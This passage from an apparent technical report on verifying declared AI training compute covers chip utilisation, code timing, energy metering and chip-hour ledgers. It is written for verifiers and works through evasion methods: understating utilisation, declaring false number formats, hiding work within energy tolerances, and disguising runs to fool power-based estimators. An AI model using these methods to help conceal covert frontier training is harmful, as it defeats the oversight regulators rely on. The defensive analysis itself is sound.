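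Small clusters can achieve higher utilisation. *Neurograf v1* (2026) describes five language models, with up to 6 billion parameters, trained on four H100 chips. It reports 9.06 × 10²¹ FLOP and 5,682 chip-hours in total, which implies an average utilisation of about 45%. Utilisation was low for the smallest model, which could not keep the chips busy. It was highest for the mid-sized models and declined again for the largest.

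The broadest evidence comes from Pedersen and colleagues, who examined 608 training jobs on a commercial H100 cluster in August and September 2025. Reported utilisation averaged 25%. It averaged 35% for jobs on 1,024 chips, the size of the cluster in the worked case, but 17% for jobs on 768 chips and 12% for jobs on 1,536. The verifier therefore can't infer utilisation from cluster size.

These figures also make the low values in the table hard to dismiss, because an operator could cite NVIDIA's own cluster as a precedent. The nine largest jobs there, each on 5,888 chips, averaged 13.6%, almost exactly what the operator in the worked case would be claiming if it attributed the whole month to its main run.

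Figures for scientific models are harder to find. AlphaFold 2 probably ran at about 20% utilisation on Google's chips, according to the rough estimate from its operation count. Pedersen and colleagues describe a model that generates physically realistic video, with a reported utilisation of 26% on 256 of NVIDIA's GB200 chips. They also describe a robotics model on 256 H100 chips that ran far more slowly than it should have because someone had accidentally left a debugging option on. The option made the chips wait while ordinary processors exchanged messages, and removing it raised utilisation 2.5-fold. Specialised scientific teams may be more prone to such mistakes than large language-model developers, because they use newer architectures and often have less reason to invest in tuning small experiments.

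### Why chips fall short of their peak

A chip can calculate only as fast as its memory supplies numbers. Multiplying two square matrices with *n* rows takes about 2*n*³ operations on 2*n*² numbers, so the chip does about *n* operations for each number it fetches. When the matrices are small, that is too few to keep the chip busy while it waits for more data. Other steps, such as rescaling the results of a layer, do only a few operations per number, so memory speed almost always limits them.

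The batch size, the amount of data a chip processes at once, sets one dimension of these matrices, so small batches reduce utilisation. They also waste work on padding, because chips multiply matrices in fixed blocks and fill any incomplete block with zeros. Pedersen and colleagues found that padding typically added 2% to 3% to the operations for well-aligned matrices with at least 4,096 rows, but could add more than 50% below 512 rows.

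Training on many chips adds delays because the chips have to combine their results after every step and often exchange parameters during it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, puts this overhead at about 10% to 15% on 64 chips for a common method of splitting up a model. On a cluster of 512 chips, scattering a job across machines at random can slow it two- to threefold because the messages congest the network.

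Developers also divide large models into pipeline stages, where each group of chips holds some of the layers and passes its results to the next. The last group is idle until the first data reach it, and the first group is idle after its forward pass until work comes back. If a batch is cut into *m* pieces and the model into *p* stages, a simple pipeline is idle for (*p* − 1)/(*m* + *p* − 1) of the time. With four stages and 12 pieces, that is 3/15, or 20%, in line with the handbook's figure of 15% to 25% for four stages. Cutting the batch into more pieces reduces the idle time but makes the matrices smaller.

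The verifier can ask about these causes. An operator that claims 20% should be able to show which delays account for the loss. If it blames the pipeline, for example, the verifier can use the number of stages and pieces to estimate how much time the pipeline could have wasted.

### How much an understated utilisation can hide

Suppose the operator declares 40% utilisation but achieves 50%. It books 252,800 chip-hours, finishes the declared training in 202,200 and has 50,600 left over.

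The leftover computation follows from the same identity. The operator books enough hours for the declared FLOP at the declared utilisation. At the true utilisation, the chips can do more in those hours by the ratio of the two rates. Subtracting the declared computation gives

hidden FLOP = declared FLOP × (true utilisation / declared utilisation − 1)

In this example, the hidden computation is 3.6 × 10²³ × (50/40 − 1) = 9 × 10²² FLOP. That is nine times the MIRI draft's threshold for approval and just under its limit for further training of an existing model. The verifier would see no unexplained hours, because the operator has assigned every hour to the main run.

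Because the formula depends on a ratio, an error of the same number of percentage points matters more at low utilisation. An operator that declared 20% and achieved 25% would also gain 9 × 10²² FLOP, while one that declared 45% and achieved 50% would gain 4 × 10²² FLOP. If scientific models do run at lower utilisation than language models, the verifier has to measure their utilisation more precisely.

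The formula assumes that the hidden job runs at the same utilisation as the declared one. A language model might well run faster than a scientific model on the same chips. The more general version is

hidden FLOP = declared FLOP × hidden job's utilisation × (1/declared utilisation − 1/true utilisation)

If the declared model ran at 25% utilization but the operator reported 20%, and the hidden language model reached 45%, the hidden computation would be 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP instead of 9 × 10²².

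The operator could do much more undeclared work if the verifier accepts a utilisation of 13.7% for the whole month. If the true utilisation were 50%, that work could reach 9.5 × 10²³ FLOP, close to the MIRI draft's limit for an entire training run.

Declaring a false number format has the same effect. If the operator declared 16-bit training at 40% of peak but trained with 8-bit numbers at 40% of the higher 8-bit peak, it would need only half the booked hours and could use the rest for another 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP in 8-bit numbers. The real gain would probably be smaller. In tests by Pedersen and colleagues on the GB200, large matrix multiplications ran about 1.8 times as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and training involves other work that doesn't speed up as much.

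Baker and colleagues' proposed remedy, assuming a high utilisation from the start, would leave some honest operators with chip-hours they could not attribute to their main run. If the verifier allowed only the hours needed at 50% utilisation, an honest operator running at 35%, the average for the NVIDIA jobs on 1,024 chips, would have 86,700 such chip-hours, or about 12% of the month's total.

### How closely the two estimates agree

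Public data give some idea of how much the two estimates can differ when no developer is known to be cheating. Erben and colleagues compared them for 23 models from Epoch AI's database whose developers had disclosed enough detail. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a spread of ± 0.68. Erben and colleagues took their upper limit, a factor of two, from earlier work by Epoch AI researchers, who had to guess some of the inputs.

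In *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025) compared the chip-hours reported in the same database with the chip-hours that the reported computation would have taken at peak rate. After excluding what they judged to be benign anomalies, they found a typical utilisation of about 27%. This comparison is possible for few models, because only 131 of the 897 entries gave both training time and number of chips.

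A tenfold disagreement, which Erben and colleagues would treat as evidence of a violation, is too loose a threshold for the worked case. Even at their full peak rate, the 1,024 chips could do only 7.3 times the declared computation in a month, so an operator would pass the test however it used the cluster.

The European Commission sets a tighter margin, 30% of the figure a provider reports. Its July 2025 guidelines accept any estimation method within that margin, but the provider must document the method, its assumptions and the uncertainty. The Commission allows this margin because providers may find it hard to be precise, for instance when they have to estimate computation before training ends. In the worked case, 30% of the declared computation is 1.08 × 10²³ FLOP, more than the 9 × 10²² FLOP that an operator could hide by declaring 40% instead of 50%.

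The assumed utilisation can determine which rules apply to a model. The 235,000 A100 hours in the *EngGPT2* report would amount to about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP at the 50% utilisation that the Commission assumes in its examples, but the developers calculated 5.5 × 10²² FLOP from their measured 21%. Only the first figure exceeds the Commission's threshold of 10²³ FLOP for a general-purpose model.

A verifier should keep the two estimates separate, although Erben and colleagues suggest combining them for reporting purposes by taking their harmonic mean, a type of average that gives more weight to the smaller number. If the chips in the worked case had run at 40% for all the metered hours, the hardware estimate would be 1.05 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost three times the declared figure. The harmonic mean of the two would be 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP, and a reader given only that number could not tell that the estimates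 disagreed.

Casper and colleagues recommend that regulators publish tolerable error margins and require a separate calculation for each activity, such as data preparation, main training and fine-tuning. Separate calculations would help because utilisation can change so much between phases. EngGPT2's training had 21% utilisation in the main phase and 8% in the later phase, so applying the 21% figure to both would overstate the later phase's computation by a factor of 2.6.

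### What hardware counters showed in 608 training jobs

Pedersen and colleagues estimated utilisation without relying on what each team reported. They took the share of clock cycles in which a chip's matrix-multiplying circuits are busy, which NVIDIA's chips record, and multiplied it by the chip's actual clock speed divided by its maximum. The result estimates how close the chip came to its peak rate and requires no information about the model.

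They first tested the method on 3,500 matrix multiplications whose exact size they knew. After they corrected for padding, the counter readings were within two percentage points of the true utilisation in at least 95% of cases for every chip and number format. They then compared the readings with the utilisation that the training software had reported for the 608 jobs. These jobs involved 26 users in total, and each ran on between 8 and 5,888 chips.

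The averages were almost identical, at 25.0% from the counters and 25.1% from the software. The figures for individual jobs matched much less closely, with a correlation of 0.53 (1 would be perfect agreement). The engineers looked into the largest discrepancies and found that the training software had miscounted the operations in two kinds of model. Leaving out the 82 affected jobs raised the correlation to 0.78.

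One of the miscounted jobs was training a mixture-of-experts model on 288 chips. The software reported a utilisation of 54%, which made the job look like one of the most efficient on the cluster, but the counters showed 26%. The model compressed its data before passing them to its specialised sub-networks, but the software counted operations as if the data were uncompressed, which inflated the count about threefold. With the correct formula, the reported utilisation fell to 18%.

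The second error affected models that combined several types of layer. The software counted every layer as the standard type and reported 25%, while the counters showed 16%. After the developers corrected the formula, the software's figures for later runs of a similar model were within about a percentage point of the counters'. The video model's reported 26% was too low because its software had left out recomputation. Including recomputation raised the figure to 33%, close to the counters' 34%.

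The people who ran these jobs had no evident reason to deceive anyone, and they used NVIDIA's own training software on NVIDIA's chips. A verifier should therefore not accept a declared utilisation just because the operator seems honest. The errors occurred mainly in unusual architectures, which are common in science. At the time of an earlier internal review, only about 20% of the work on NVIDIA's clusters reported a utilisation.

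Counters could expose the understated utilisation in the worked case. If the operator declared 40% utilisation but the chips averaged 50% during the booked hours, the counters would record about 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP, a quarter more than the declared model needed. The operator would have to explain the extra operations, perhaps as recomputation.

The counters measure how much arithmetic the chips do, regardless of which model it is for. If an operator exaggerated the operation count of its declared model and used the difference for a second job, the total could match the counters exactly. The verifier therefore still has to count the declared model's operations from the code. Erben and colleagues point out that the verifier also cannot separate the utilisation of two programs sharing a chip.

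Some uncertainty also remains in ordinary use. For the jobs on 1,024 chips, the reported and measured figures differed by 4.1 percentage points on average. An error of that size over the 252,800 chip-hours booked in the worked case would amount to 3.7 × 10²² FLOP, more than three times the MIRI draft's threshold for approval. Pedersen and colleagues designed their system for a company monitoring its own clusters, so a verifier would need some way to ensure that the operator had not altered the readings.

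### Timing the declared code

The most direct way to narrow the range is to run the declared training code briefly and time each step. A step processes one batch and updates the model's parameters once. The utilisation is the number of operations in a step divided by the number the chips could have done at peak speed in the same time. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a set of tests for AI computing systems, uses this method. Its software reads the model's architecture, batch size, input length and number of chips from a description of the job, and takes the step time from a recording of the chips' activity.

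Suppose the model in the worked case processes 4 million tokens per step. Each step then takes 7.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the whole run takes 500,000 steps. On 1,024 chips, a step would last 1.78 seconds at 40% utilisation and 1.42 seconds at 50%, a difference that is easy to measure. A one-hour test would cover about 2,000 steps and use 1,024 chip-hours, about 0.14% of the month's total.

Once the verifier knows the step time, it no longer needs the utilisation or the peak rate. It can calculate the hours directly:

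chip-hours = steps × seconds per step × chips / 3,600

At 1.78 seconds per step, 500,000 steps take about 252,800 chip-hours. Using a measured step time avoids arguments about sparse models, clock speeds and the peak rate for each number format, as long as the test uses the same code and settings as the real run.

A short test can represent a long run if the speed is steady. *Neurograf v1* reports that step time and utilisation stayed roughly constant throughout each of its five runs. The EngGPT2 run was less steady, with utilisation averaging 21% and peaking at 31%. If the verifier had timed only a stretch near the peak, it would have expected the run to take about two-thirds of the hours it took, and the developers would have had to explain the rest. The verifier should therefore time the code at several points, starting from saved versions of the model, and test each phase separately.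 ESM Cambrian, for example, would need two tests because it trained on inputs of 512 tokens and later on inputs of 2,048.

The test should also use the full cluster. On fewer chips, the code would spend less time on communication and would probably run at a higher utilisation, so the verifier would expect too few hours for the real run. The verifier should allow separately for the slow period after each restart, which accounted for the difference between 21% and 18% in the Beam report.

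An operator with something to hide would want the test to run slowly, because a slow test justifies more hours. The debugging option that slowed NVIDIA's robotics model shows how much a single setting can slow a job. The verifier can choose which machines the test runs on, compare its speed with that of similar models on the same chips, and have its own engineers look for avoidable delays in a recording of the chips' activity. If the engineers can make the code much faster with ordinary changes, the operator should have to explain why it did not make them, since it was paying for the chips.

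The test measures the speed of the code that the operator handed over, and the operator might have a faster version. The verifier can check for one in the logs of the real run, which normally record how long each step took. Those times should match the step times in the test. Rerunning samples of the real work can help establish whether the logs are genuine.

Even if the verifier could predict the hours for the main run to within 5%, an operator could hide up to about 1.8 × 10²² FLOP in them. That is a fifth of what the understatement from 50% to 40% would have allowed, but almost twice the amount for which the MIRI draft would require approval.

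## Checking the declared computation against energy use

An operator can edit its logs or hand over a slow version of its code, but its chips can't run without electricity. To compare a meter reading with the declaration, the verifier has to work out how much energy the declared work should have taken, which is much harder than measuring the electricity.

### What a meter sees at the chip, the rack and the building

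NVIDIA's data-centre chips have a built-in sensor that measures the power entering the circuit board. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested these sensors on more than 70 chips and found errors of about 5% of the reading, rather than the 5 watts stated in NVIDIA's documentation. On the A100 and H100, the sensor measures power for only a quarter of the running time. Readings for one short program on an A100 ranged from 80 to 200 watts, depending on when the sensor sampled it. *PowerSensor3* (2025), which presents an external meter for such chips, adds that NVIDIA's sensors update only about ten times a second.

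Errors from missed samples tend to average out over a month, but averaging doesn't correct a sensor that always reads 5% low. The operator also controls the hardware and software that report the readings, so a verifier could use the sensor to study a workload but not to catch a dishonest operator.

The next place to measure is the rack, the cabinet that holds the servers. Its power distribution units can record the power each server draws, including the power used by ordinary processors, memory and fans. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports measurements taken this way on an eight-chip H100 server at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Some cooling counts as computing at this level because this type of server has 12 fan modules, whose power is included in the reading (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025,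 *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*). In the Brookhaven setup, the heat exchanger on the rack's door was on a separate distribution unit, so the server's reading left it out.

A meter on the building's supply also covers transformers, backup batteries, chillers and pumps. The verifier has fewer cables to secure there, and no chip in the building can draw power without the meter recording it, as long as the verifier also meters any generators on the site. However, a hidden job is harder to detect because it makes up a smaller share of the measured total.

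Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, expect that verifiers could realistically add meters at the rack or where power enters the building, for example by clamping them around a cable, and take about ten readings a second. That rate is often high enough to show the repeating pattern of training steps, which may help identify the kind of workload. Comparing a month's energy use with a declaration requires only the total.

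### Taking out cooling and idle draw

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) measures a building's overhead as its total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard et al., 2026) puts the computing equipment's share at up to 90% of a site's load, and a 90% share corresponds to a PUE of about 1.11. A verifier with only a building meter can estimate the computing equipment's electricity use by dividing the meter reading by the PUE.

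The operator might overstate the PUE. If it reported 1.2 when the true figure was 1.11, the verifier would attribute about 8% too little electricity to the computers. The PUE can also change with the weather and with how busy the site is. It is safer to put meters on the racks, or to measure the cooling plant's electricity use separately and subtract it from the site's total.

Chips also draw power when idle. Latif's team measured 1.86 kW on an idle eight-chip server, or about 230 W per chip. Vercellino and colleagues measured 72.5 W for an idle H100 and 64.1 W for an idle ordinary processor. Their servers had four H100s and two ordinary processors each, which comes to about 105 W per H100, excluding memory, fans and networking. The first per-chip figure is more than twice the second, partly because they cover different equipment, so a verifier should measure idle draw at the site being checked.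 The operator could stop all jobs for a few minutes while the verifier takes a reading.

Subtracting idle draw leaves the energy that the work added, but any error in the idle figure is multiplied by the number of chips and hours. In the worked case, an error of 0.1 kW per chip would come to 74 megawatt-hours (MWh) over the month.

### Idle or busy: the worked case

Suppose the operator's ledger accounts for 642,800 of the month's 737,280 chip-hours, with the chips busy for 532,800 and idle for 110,000. The ledger doesn't cover the remaining 94,480 chip-hours, but the operator says the chips were idle then too.

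If a busy chip draws 1.44 kW and an idle one 0.6 kW, including its share of the server, the network and the cooling, the busy hours should use 767 MWh. The idle hours, including the unexplained ones, should use 123 MWh, for a total of 890 MWh. If a second job kept the chips busy in the unexplained hours, each of those hours would add 0.84 kWh. The meter would then read 969 MWh, which is 79 MWh or 9% more.

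Both assumed figures are higher than the published measurements. The Brookhaven server drew 7.92 kW (0.99 kW per chip) while training a language model and 8.43 kW in a stress test. The manufacturer rates it at 10.2 kW. If computers take 90% of a site's electricity, a busy chip accounts for 1.10 kW at the building's meter and an idle one for 0.26 kW, each 0.34 kW below the assumed figure. Network switches and storage, which a server's meter doesn't cover, might explain some of the difference.

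The power assumed for a busy chip is closer to a peak than to an average. Epoch AI estimates a cluster's peak demand by multiplying the chips' rated power by 1.82 to account for other equipment, then by the power usage effectiveness (PUE). For the H100, rated at 700 W, this gives 1.27 kW per chip before cooling and 1.44 kW with a PUE of 1.13.

These differences barely affect the extra energy a second job would use, because a busy chip draws 0.84 kW more than an idle one in either case. With the measured figures, the month's total would be about 639 MWh without the second job and 718 MWh with it. The job would then add 12% to the total instead of 9%, so the assumed figures make the verifier's task look slightly harder than it is.

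### When the difference would show

A good meter can easily measure a 9% difference. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) describes tests on an H100 server with a calibrated external meter, accurate to 0.07% of the reading plus 0.04% of the meter's range. If every server had a meter this accurate, the total in the worked case would be off by less than 2 MWh. A constant 5% error, like that of the chips' own sensors, would put the total off by about 45 MWh, more than half the energy the second job adds.

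The larger uncertainty is in the 890 MWh that the verifier expects. Newkirk and colleagues fitted a model that predicts a server's power from the operations in each training step, and its predictions were wrong by 11.4% on average. An error of that size in the worked case would be 101 MWh, enough to hide the second job. Estimates based on the manufacturer's rating were wrong by 27% to 37%.

Power is hard to predict because it varies so much between legitimate training jobs. Newkirk and colleagues analysed nine workloads and found that average power ranged from 4.6 to 7.8 kW per eight-chip server. Changing a single setting can also greatly change energy use. Latif and colleagues trained the same image classifier twice, with the same data and number of passes, using batches of 512 and then 4,096 images. The small batches left the chips idle at times, and the run took 27 hours and used 123 kWh.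 The run with large batches took about five hours and used 30 kWh. Idle draw over the longer run explains less than half of the extra energy. An operator that declared the inefficient version could justify four times as much electricity for the same training.

The verifier can avoid most of this uncertainty by measuring the energy the declared code uses while timing it on the operator's own servers. If the test predicted the month's energy to within 2%, the expected total would be uncertain by about 18 MWh, and an extra 79 MWh would be well outside that range.

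Meters on individual racks would make the second job easier to detect. The 94,480 unexplained chip-hours equal 131 chips running all month, or about 16 servers. A building meter shows those servers' activity as a 9% increase, while a meter on one of the servers would show 7.92 kW, more than four times the idle reading of 1.86 kW. The operator could spread the job over many servers, but each hour of work would still raise the reading on a server that was supposed to be idle.

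All of this assumes that the operator reports the unexplained hours as idle. If it attributes them to trials or to a slow main run, the verifier expects the chips to be busy, and an honest operator would have used 969 MWh. The verifier can then detect a second job from the meter readings only if the declared and hidden work together use more energy than the declared work could have used alone.

### Why the energy per operation varies

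Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how much hidden work could escape detection in that situation. They start from a simple model of a chip:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

Overhead is the energy the chip uses regardless of the arithmetic, including the energy lost to current leaking through its transistors. If the energy per operation were constant, the verifier could subtract the overhead from the measured energy and divide the rest by the energy per operation to get the number of operations. But the operator can change the energy per operation, and the meter measures only the total. A few operations that each use a lot of energy can produce the same reading as many that each use little.

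A chip uses energy mainly when its circuits switch between 0 and 1. The power this takes is *αCV²f*, where *C* is the electrical capacitance of the circuits, *α* is the fraction of it that switches in each clock cycle, *V* is the voltage and *f* is the clock speed. A chip that completes *N* operations per cycle does *Nf* operations per second. Dividing the power by that rate gives

energy per operation = *αCV²* / *N*

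Clock speed cancels out because a faster clock increases the chip's power draw and its rate of operations in the same proportion. The energy per operation therefore depends only on the other quantities.

The number format affects *C* and *N*. Multiplying 32-bit numbers requires wider circuits than multiplying 8-bit ones, and the chip completes fewer operations per cycle. On an NVIDIA A100, Kimpson and colleagues found that the format using the most energy per operation typically used 13.5 times as much as the format using the least.

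The data values affect *α*. If a circuit receives the same bits repeatedly, little in it switches, and multiplying zeros takes the least energy. When the bits change at every step, much more of the circuit switches. On the A100, changing the data values made a 1.88-fold difference, with the format and everything else unchanged. Fetching the data from more distant memory made only a 4% difference in these tests, because the chip did many operations on each number it fetched. A job limited by memory speed would probably show a larger effect.

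Energy use depends on the square of the voltage, and chips raise the voltage when they run at a higher clock speed. Kimpson and colleagues couldn't set the clock speed on the machine they used, so they relied on published figures. Voltages typically vary by about 10% either way, so energy use can differ by a factor of up to (1.1/0.9)², or about 1.5.

Without the voltage effect, measured energy use ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules per operation (a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule). One joule could therefore power anywhere from 51 billion to 1.3 trillion operations, so a verifier who knew nothing about the work could learn very little from an energy reading.

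### Two limits on hidden work

The calculation assumes that the meter is accurate and secure and that the declared work really ran, while the operator controls everything else. The second assumption has to be established by rerunning samples or by some other method.

An honest operator might have had an expensive month, with costly data values and high overhead, so the verifier has to accept any reading up to that level. A dishonest operator could do the declared work as cheaply as possible and spend the energy it saves on hidden work. This gives an energy limit:

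hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × (*r*high − *r*low) + spare overhead energy) / *r*hidden

Here *r*high and *r*low are the most and least energy a declared operation could take, and *r*hidden is the least a hidden operation could take. Spare overhead energy is the difference between the highest and lowest plausible overhead.

For declared work in 16-bit numbers, the A100 measurements gave 2.19 picojoules for *r*high and 1.10 for *r*low. Each declared operation could therefore free up the difference, 1.09 picojoules. The hidden operations that used the least energy were in 8-bit integers, at 0.51 picojoules each, so the difference is enough for about two of them. The overhead ranged from 59.8 to 101.0 watts, after an allowance for meter error. The lowest reading came from a cold chip with no program loaded, and the highest from a chip that had just finished a heavy job.

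The second limit is capacity, because hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free:

hidden operations ≤ (1 − declared share of capacity) × speed ratio × capacity

Capacity is the number of operations the chip could do at its peak rate in the declared format. The speed ratio is 2 if the hidden work uses 8-bit numbers and the declared work uses 16-bit numbers, and 1 if both use the same format.

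Undeclared work is limited by both the chip's free time and the extra electricity use that declared work can cover, and the smaller limit applies. More declared work leaves less free time but provides more cover, so the worst case for the verifier is where the two limits are equal. On the A100, that happened when declared work took up 42% of capacity, and the limit there was 1.16 times the chip's capacity. The limit can exceed capacity because capacity is counted in the slower 16-bit operations.

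What the operator declares therefore affects how much it could hide. The main run in the worked case would use 13.7% of the cluster's capacity over the month. At that share, the A100 figures give an energy limit of about 0.55.

### How much an A100 could hide

The figure of 1.16 is an upper limit because it assumes that the operator can minimize the energy used by the declared work, the overhead and the hidden work all at once, which perhaps no real program can do. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also tried to hide work in practice. They compared pairs of ten-second runs that did the same declared work and used almost the same energy, although one run in each pair also did undeclared work. The most undeclared work that passed the energy test took up 0.41 of the chip's capacity, while the declared work took up about 0.22.

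With a secure meter and a check on the declared number format, the most an operator could hide on an A100 is therefore somewhere between 0.41 and 1.16 times its capacity. If the same ratios applied to the worked case's capacity of 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, even the lower figure would be about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is three times the declared run and slightly above the MIRI draft's limit.

The table shows how far the ceiling falls as a verifier gathers more evidence and adds each restriction to the ones above it. The last column applies the A100 shares to the worked case only as an illustration.

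| What the verifier knows or assumes | Ceiling on hidden work, as a share of capacity | Same share of the worked case (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Secure meter and confirmed number format | 1.16 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Energy cost of the declared work, from rerunning it at a known clock speed | 0.34 | 8.9 × 10²³ |
| Hidden work costs at least as much energy as a measured language-model layer | 0.071 | 1.9 × 10²³ |
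| The chip stayed warm, with a program loaded | 0.059 | 1.5 × 10²³ |

Rerunning the declared work (re-execution) lets the verifier measure its energy use with the real data, instead of having to allow for energy-intensive data values. Some uncertainty remains because the verifier's chips differ slightly from the operator's. On three other A100s, the energy measurements agreed to within 2% or 3%. Kimpson and colleagues assumed an error of 0.05 picojoules per operation, which gives 0.34. An error of 0.2 picojoules, which they consider possible between chips from different manufacturers, would give about 0.54.

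The clock speed matters because it determines the voltage. If the verifier reruns the work at a different speed from the operator's, the energy per operation could differ by a factor of about 1.5. The ceiling would then stay at about 1, and the rerun would achieve almost nothing. In principle, the chip could report its clock speed securely, the site could fix the speed, or an antenna near the rack might detect it, but no verifier can use any of these methods yet.

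The third restriction has the largest effect but is the hardest to justify. The hidden operations that used the least energy in the tests multiplied zeros, which produces nothing useful. Kimpson and colleagues therefore measured a layer from a real language model as it processed text in 8-bit numbers. The layer used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, about five times as much as multiplying zeros. A verifier that relied on this figure would be assuming that no useful hidden job could use less energy per operation, which Kimpson and colleagues do not claim. They tested two versions of one layer from an already trained model.

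The final restriction excludes the cold chip's low overhead, since a chip that works all month doesn't cool down. Most of the remaining ceiling of 0.059 comes from uncertainty about the overhead. Measuring the overhead directly could lower the ceiling to about 0.030.

Even 0.059 of the worked case's capacity is about 15 times the computation at which the MIRI draft would require approval. To reach that figure, a verifier would also need several things it does not yet have.

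The verifier can instead assume that the hidden job uses 16-bit numbers. This lowers the ceiling from 1.16 to 0.66, or from 0.34 to 0.23 if the verifier can also rerun the declared work at a known clock speed. Kimpson and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable because a covert attempt at frontier training would very probably need 16-bit numbers. The assumption is weaker for the H100, which, unlike the A100, supports training with 8-bit floating-point numbers.

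### What the A100 figures leave out

The measurements come from one chip model, on one cluster, with one version of NVIDIA's driver software. The equations should apply to an H100, but the verifier would have to repeat the energy measurements on that chip.

Several simplifications make the ceiling of 1.16 too low. The energy readings came from the chips' built-in counters. A meter on the power supply would also measure conversion losses and cooling, which would widen the range of plausible overhead. The clock speed stayed within about 3% during the main tests, so the ceiling does not account for an operator that changes the speed to use less energy per operation.

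Other simplifications make the ceiling too high. The calculation assumes that every energy requirement is at its lowest at once, and its capacity limit uses the published peak rates. Using the speeds the test programs actually reached would lower the ceiling from 1.16 to 0.91. The calculation also uses only the total energy. A real chip cannot change its power draw arbitrarily from moment to moment, so a verifier who also checked when the energy was used could probably rule out some ways of hiding work.

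No version of the calculation covers a whole building, either. The operator can divide the declared work unevenly among its chips, leaving some nearly full and others nearly empty, and each chip has its own energy and capacity limits. The chips also share power supplies and cooling. Kimpson and colleagues leave this problem open, and applying their shares to 1,024 chips as if the chips were one large chip does not solve it.

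### Estimating computation directly from readings

Another experiment from 2026 was more encouraging. A researcher connected two NVIDIA V100s, an older chip model, and tried to estimate the computation in small training runs without looking at the code. The estimator used the chips' power draw, how often their memory was active, and how much data passed between them.

The researcher ran 88 versions of a language-model training program, with different model shapes, batch sizes and input lengths. All of them used 16-bit numbers and kept the chips busy at least 80% of the time. The researcher calibrated the estimator on two-thirds of the versions and tested it on the rest, repeating this with 200 random splits.

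A simple formula that used all three signals had a median error of 15.1%. With power alone the error fell to 12.9%, so the other two signals had made the estimates worse. A small neural network reduced the error to 10.4%, similar to the 11.4% average error that Newkirk and colleagues found when they predicted power from operations. The two studies used different chips and worked in opposite directions, and together they suggest that energy use and computation can be predicted from each other to within about 10% for typical honest training.

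The researcher then designed training runs to mislead the estimator. The most effective approach raised the median error to about 25%, and in the worst case the estimate was 41% too low. An error that large would make a run of 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP look like the 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP declared in the worked case. The neural network version of the estimator was the most accurate on ordinary runs but the easiest to mislead. A separate program that detected when jobs started and stopped also made mistakes, and in one test it counted a single run as four.

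The V100 study's 10.4% error suggests that power readings measure computation fairly well, while the A100 study concludes that they constrain it only weakly. The results are compatible because the 10.4% is a typical error and the A100 result is a worst case. The V100 study tested ordinary training programs after calibration on the same machine. The number format was fixed and the chips were always busy, which removed much of the variation in energy per operation. The A100 study calculates the most that an operator could hide by choosing the format of the hidden work and the data values for both jobs.

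The V100 study also limited how runs could be disguised. Every disguised run still trained a language model in 16-bit numbers, and the researcher excluded any disguise that more than doubled the chip-hours. The researcher both built the estimator and devised the disguises, so an independent team might have found more effective ones.

The V100 errors are also shares of the computation in a run, whereas the A100 figures are shares of what the chip could have done at full speed. In the A100 experiment, the chip did declared work equal to 0.22 of its capacity and hidden work equal to 0.41. A verifier who accepted the declaration would therefore have missed about 65% of the operations, compared with 41% in the worst V100 case. But the hidden operations were less demanding 8-bit arithmetic, and the experiment did not show that an operator could train a useful model with them.

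## Accounting for failed runs, idle chips and hyperparameter sweeps

The main run takes up only about a third of the chip-hours in the worked case. The operator has to assign the rest to failures, trials and idle time. Its ledger for the month looks like this:

| Entry | Chip-hours | Share of the month |
|---|---|---|
| Main run | 252,800 | 34.3% |
| Restarts after failures | 40,000 | 5.4% |
| Sweeps | 240,000 | 32.6% |
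| Idle and maintenance | 110,000 | 14.9% |
| Unexplained | 94,480 | 12.8% |
| Total | 737,280 | 100% |

The verifier can check the main-run entry by timing the code. The operator's other three entries add up to 390,000 chip-hours, more than half the month's total, and most of that work produced no finished model to inspect.

*Tracing the Evolution of Oracle Bone Characters Across Three Millennia* (2026), a machine-learning study of ancient Chinese writing, totals its computing time by multiplying the number of chips allocated to each job by the hours the job lasted, then adding up the results, with each job counted once. Failed jobs and hyperparameter sweeps have their own categories. Counting allocated chips matters because a job that reserves 64 chips and uses 40 still prevents other jobs from using the remaining 24.

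Keeping the records is harder. *Deeper Backpropagation or More Updates?* (2026), a study that used only eight chips, lists 413 recorded intervals of work totalling 577 chip-hours and still describes its accounting as incomplete. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports that its developers kept settings, raw logs and performance recordings for some experiments but not for others. Honest operators will have similar gaps in their records unless a rule specifies in advance what they must keep.

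Misleading units can also cause errors. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report on a cluster of 504 NVIDIA B200 chips in South Korea, says that repeated failed restarts took about 35 "GPU-hours", or 2.7% of total training time. The total was 1,294 hours on 480 chips at a time, so the 35 must be hours on all 480 chips, or about 17,000 chip-hours. A verifier who took the unit literally would underestimate the computing time lost to these restarts by a factor of 480.

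### How much time failures cost

In most large training runs, all the chips work in step, so a single faulty chip can stop the whole job. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100 chips, which is about 3.8 a day for every 1,000 eight-chip servers. Hardware caused 78% of them. Meta still spent more than 90% of the time training, because its software handled most recoveries automatically.

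More recent figures from large companies are better. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta job on about 32,000 chips that had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers and spent 95% to 97% of its time training. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a three-month job on 9,600 chips spent up to 97% of its time training.

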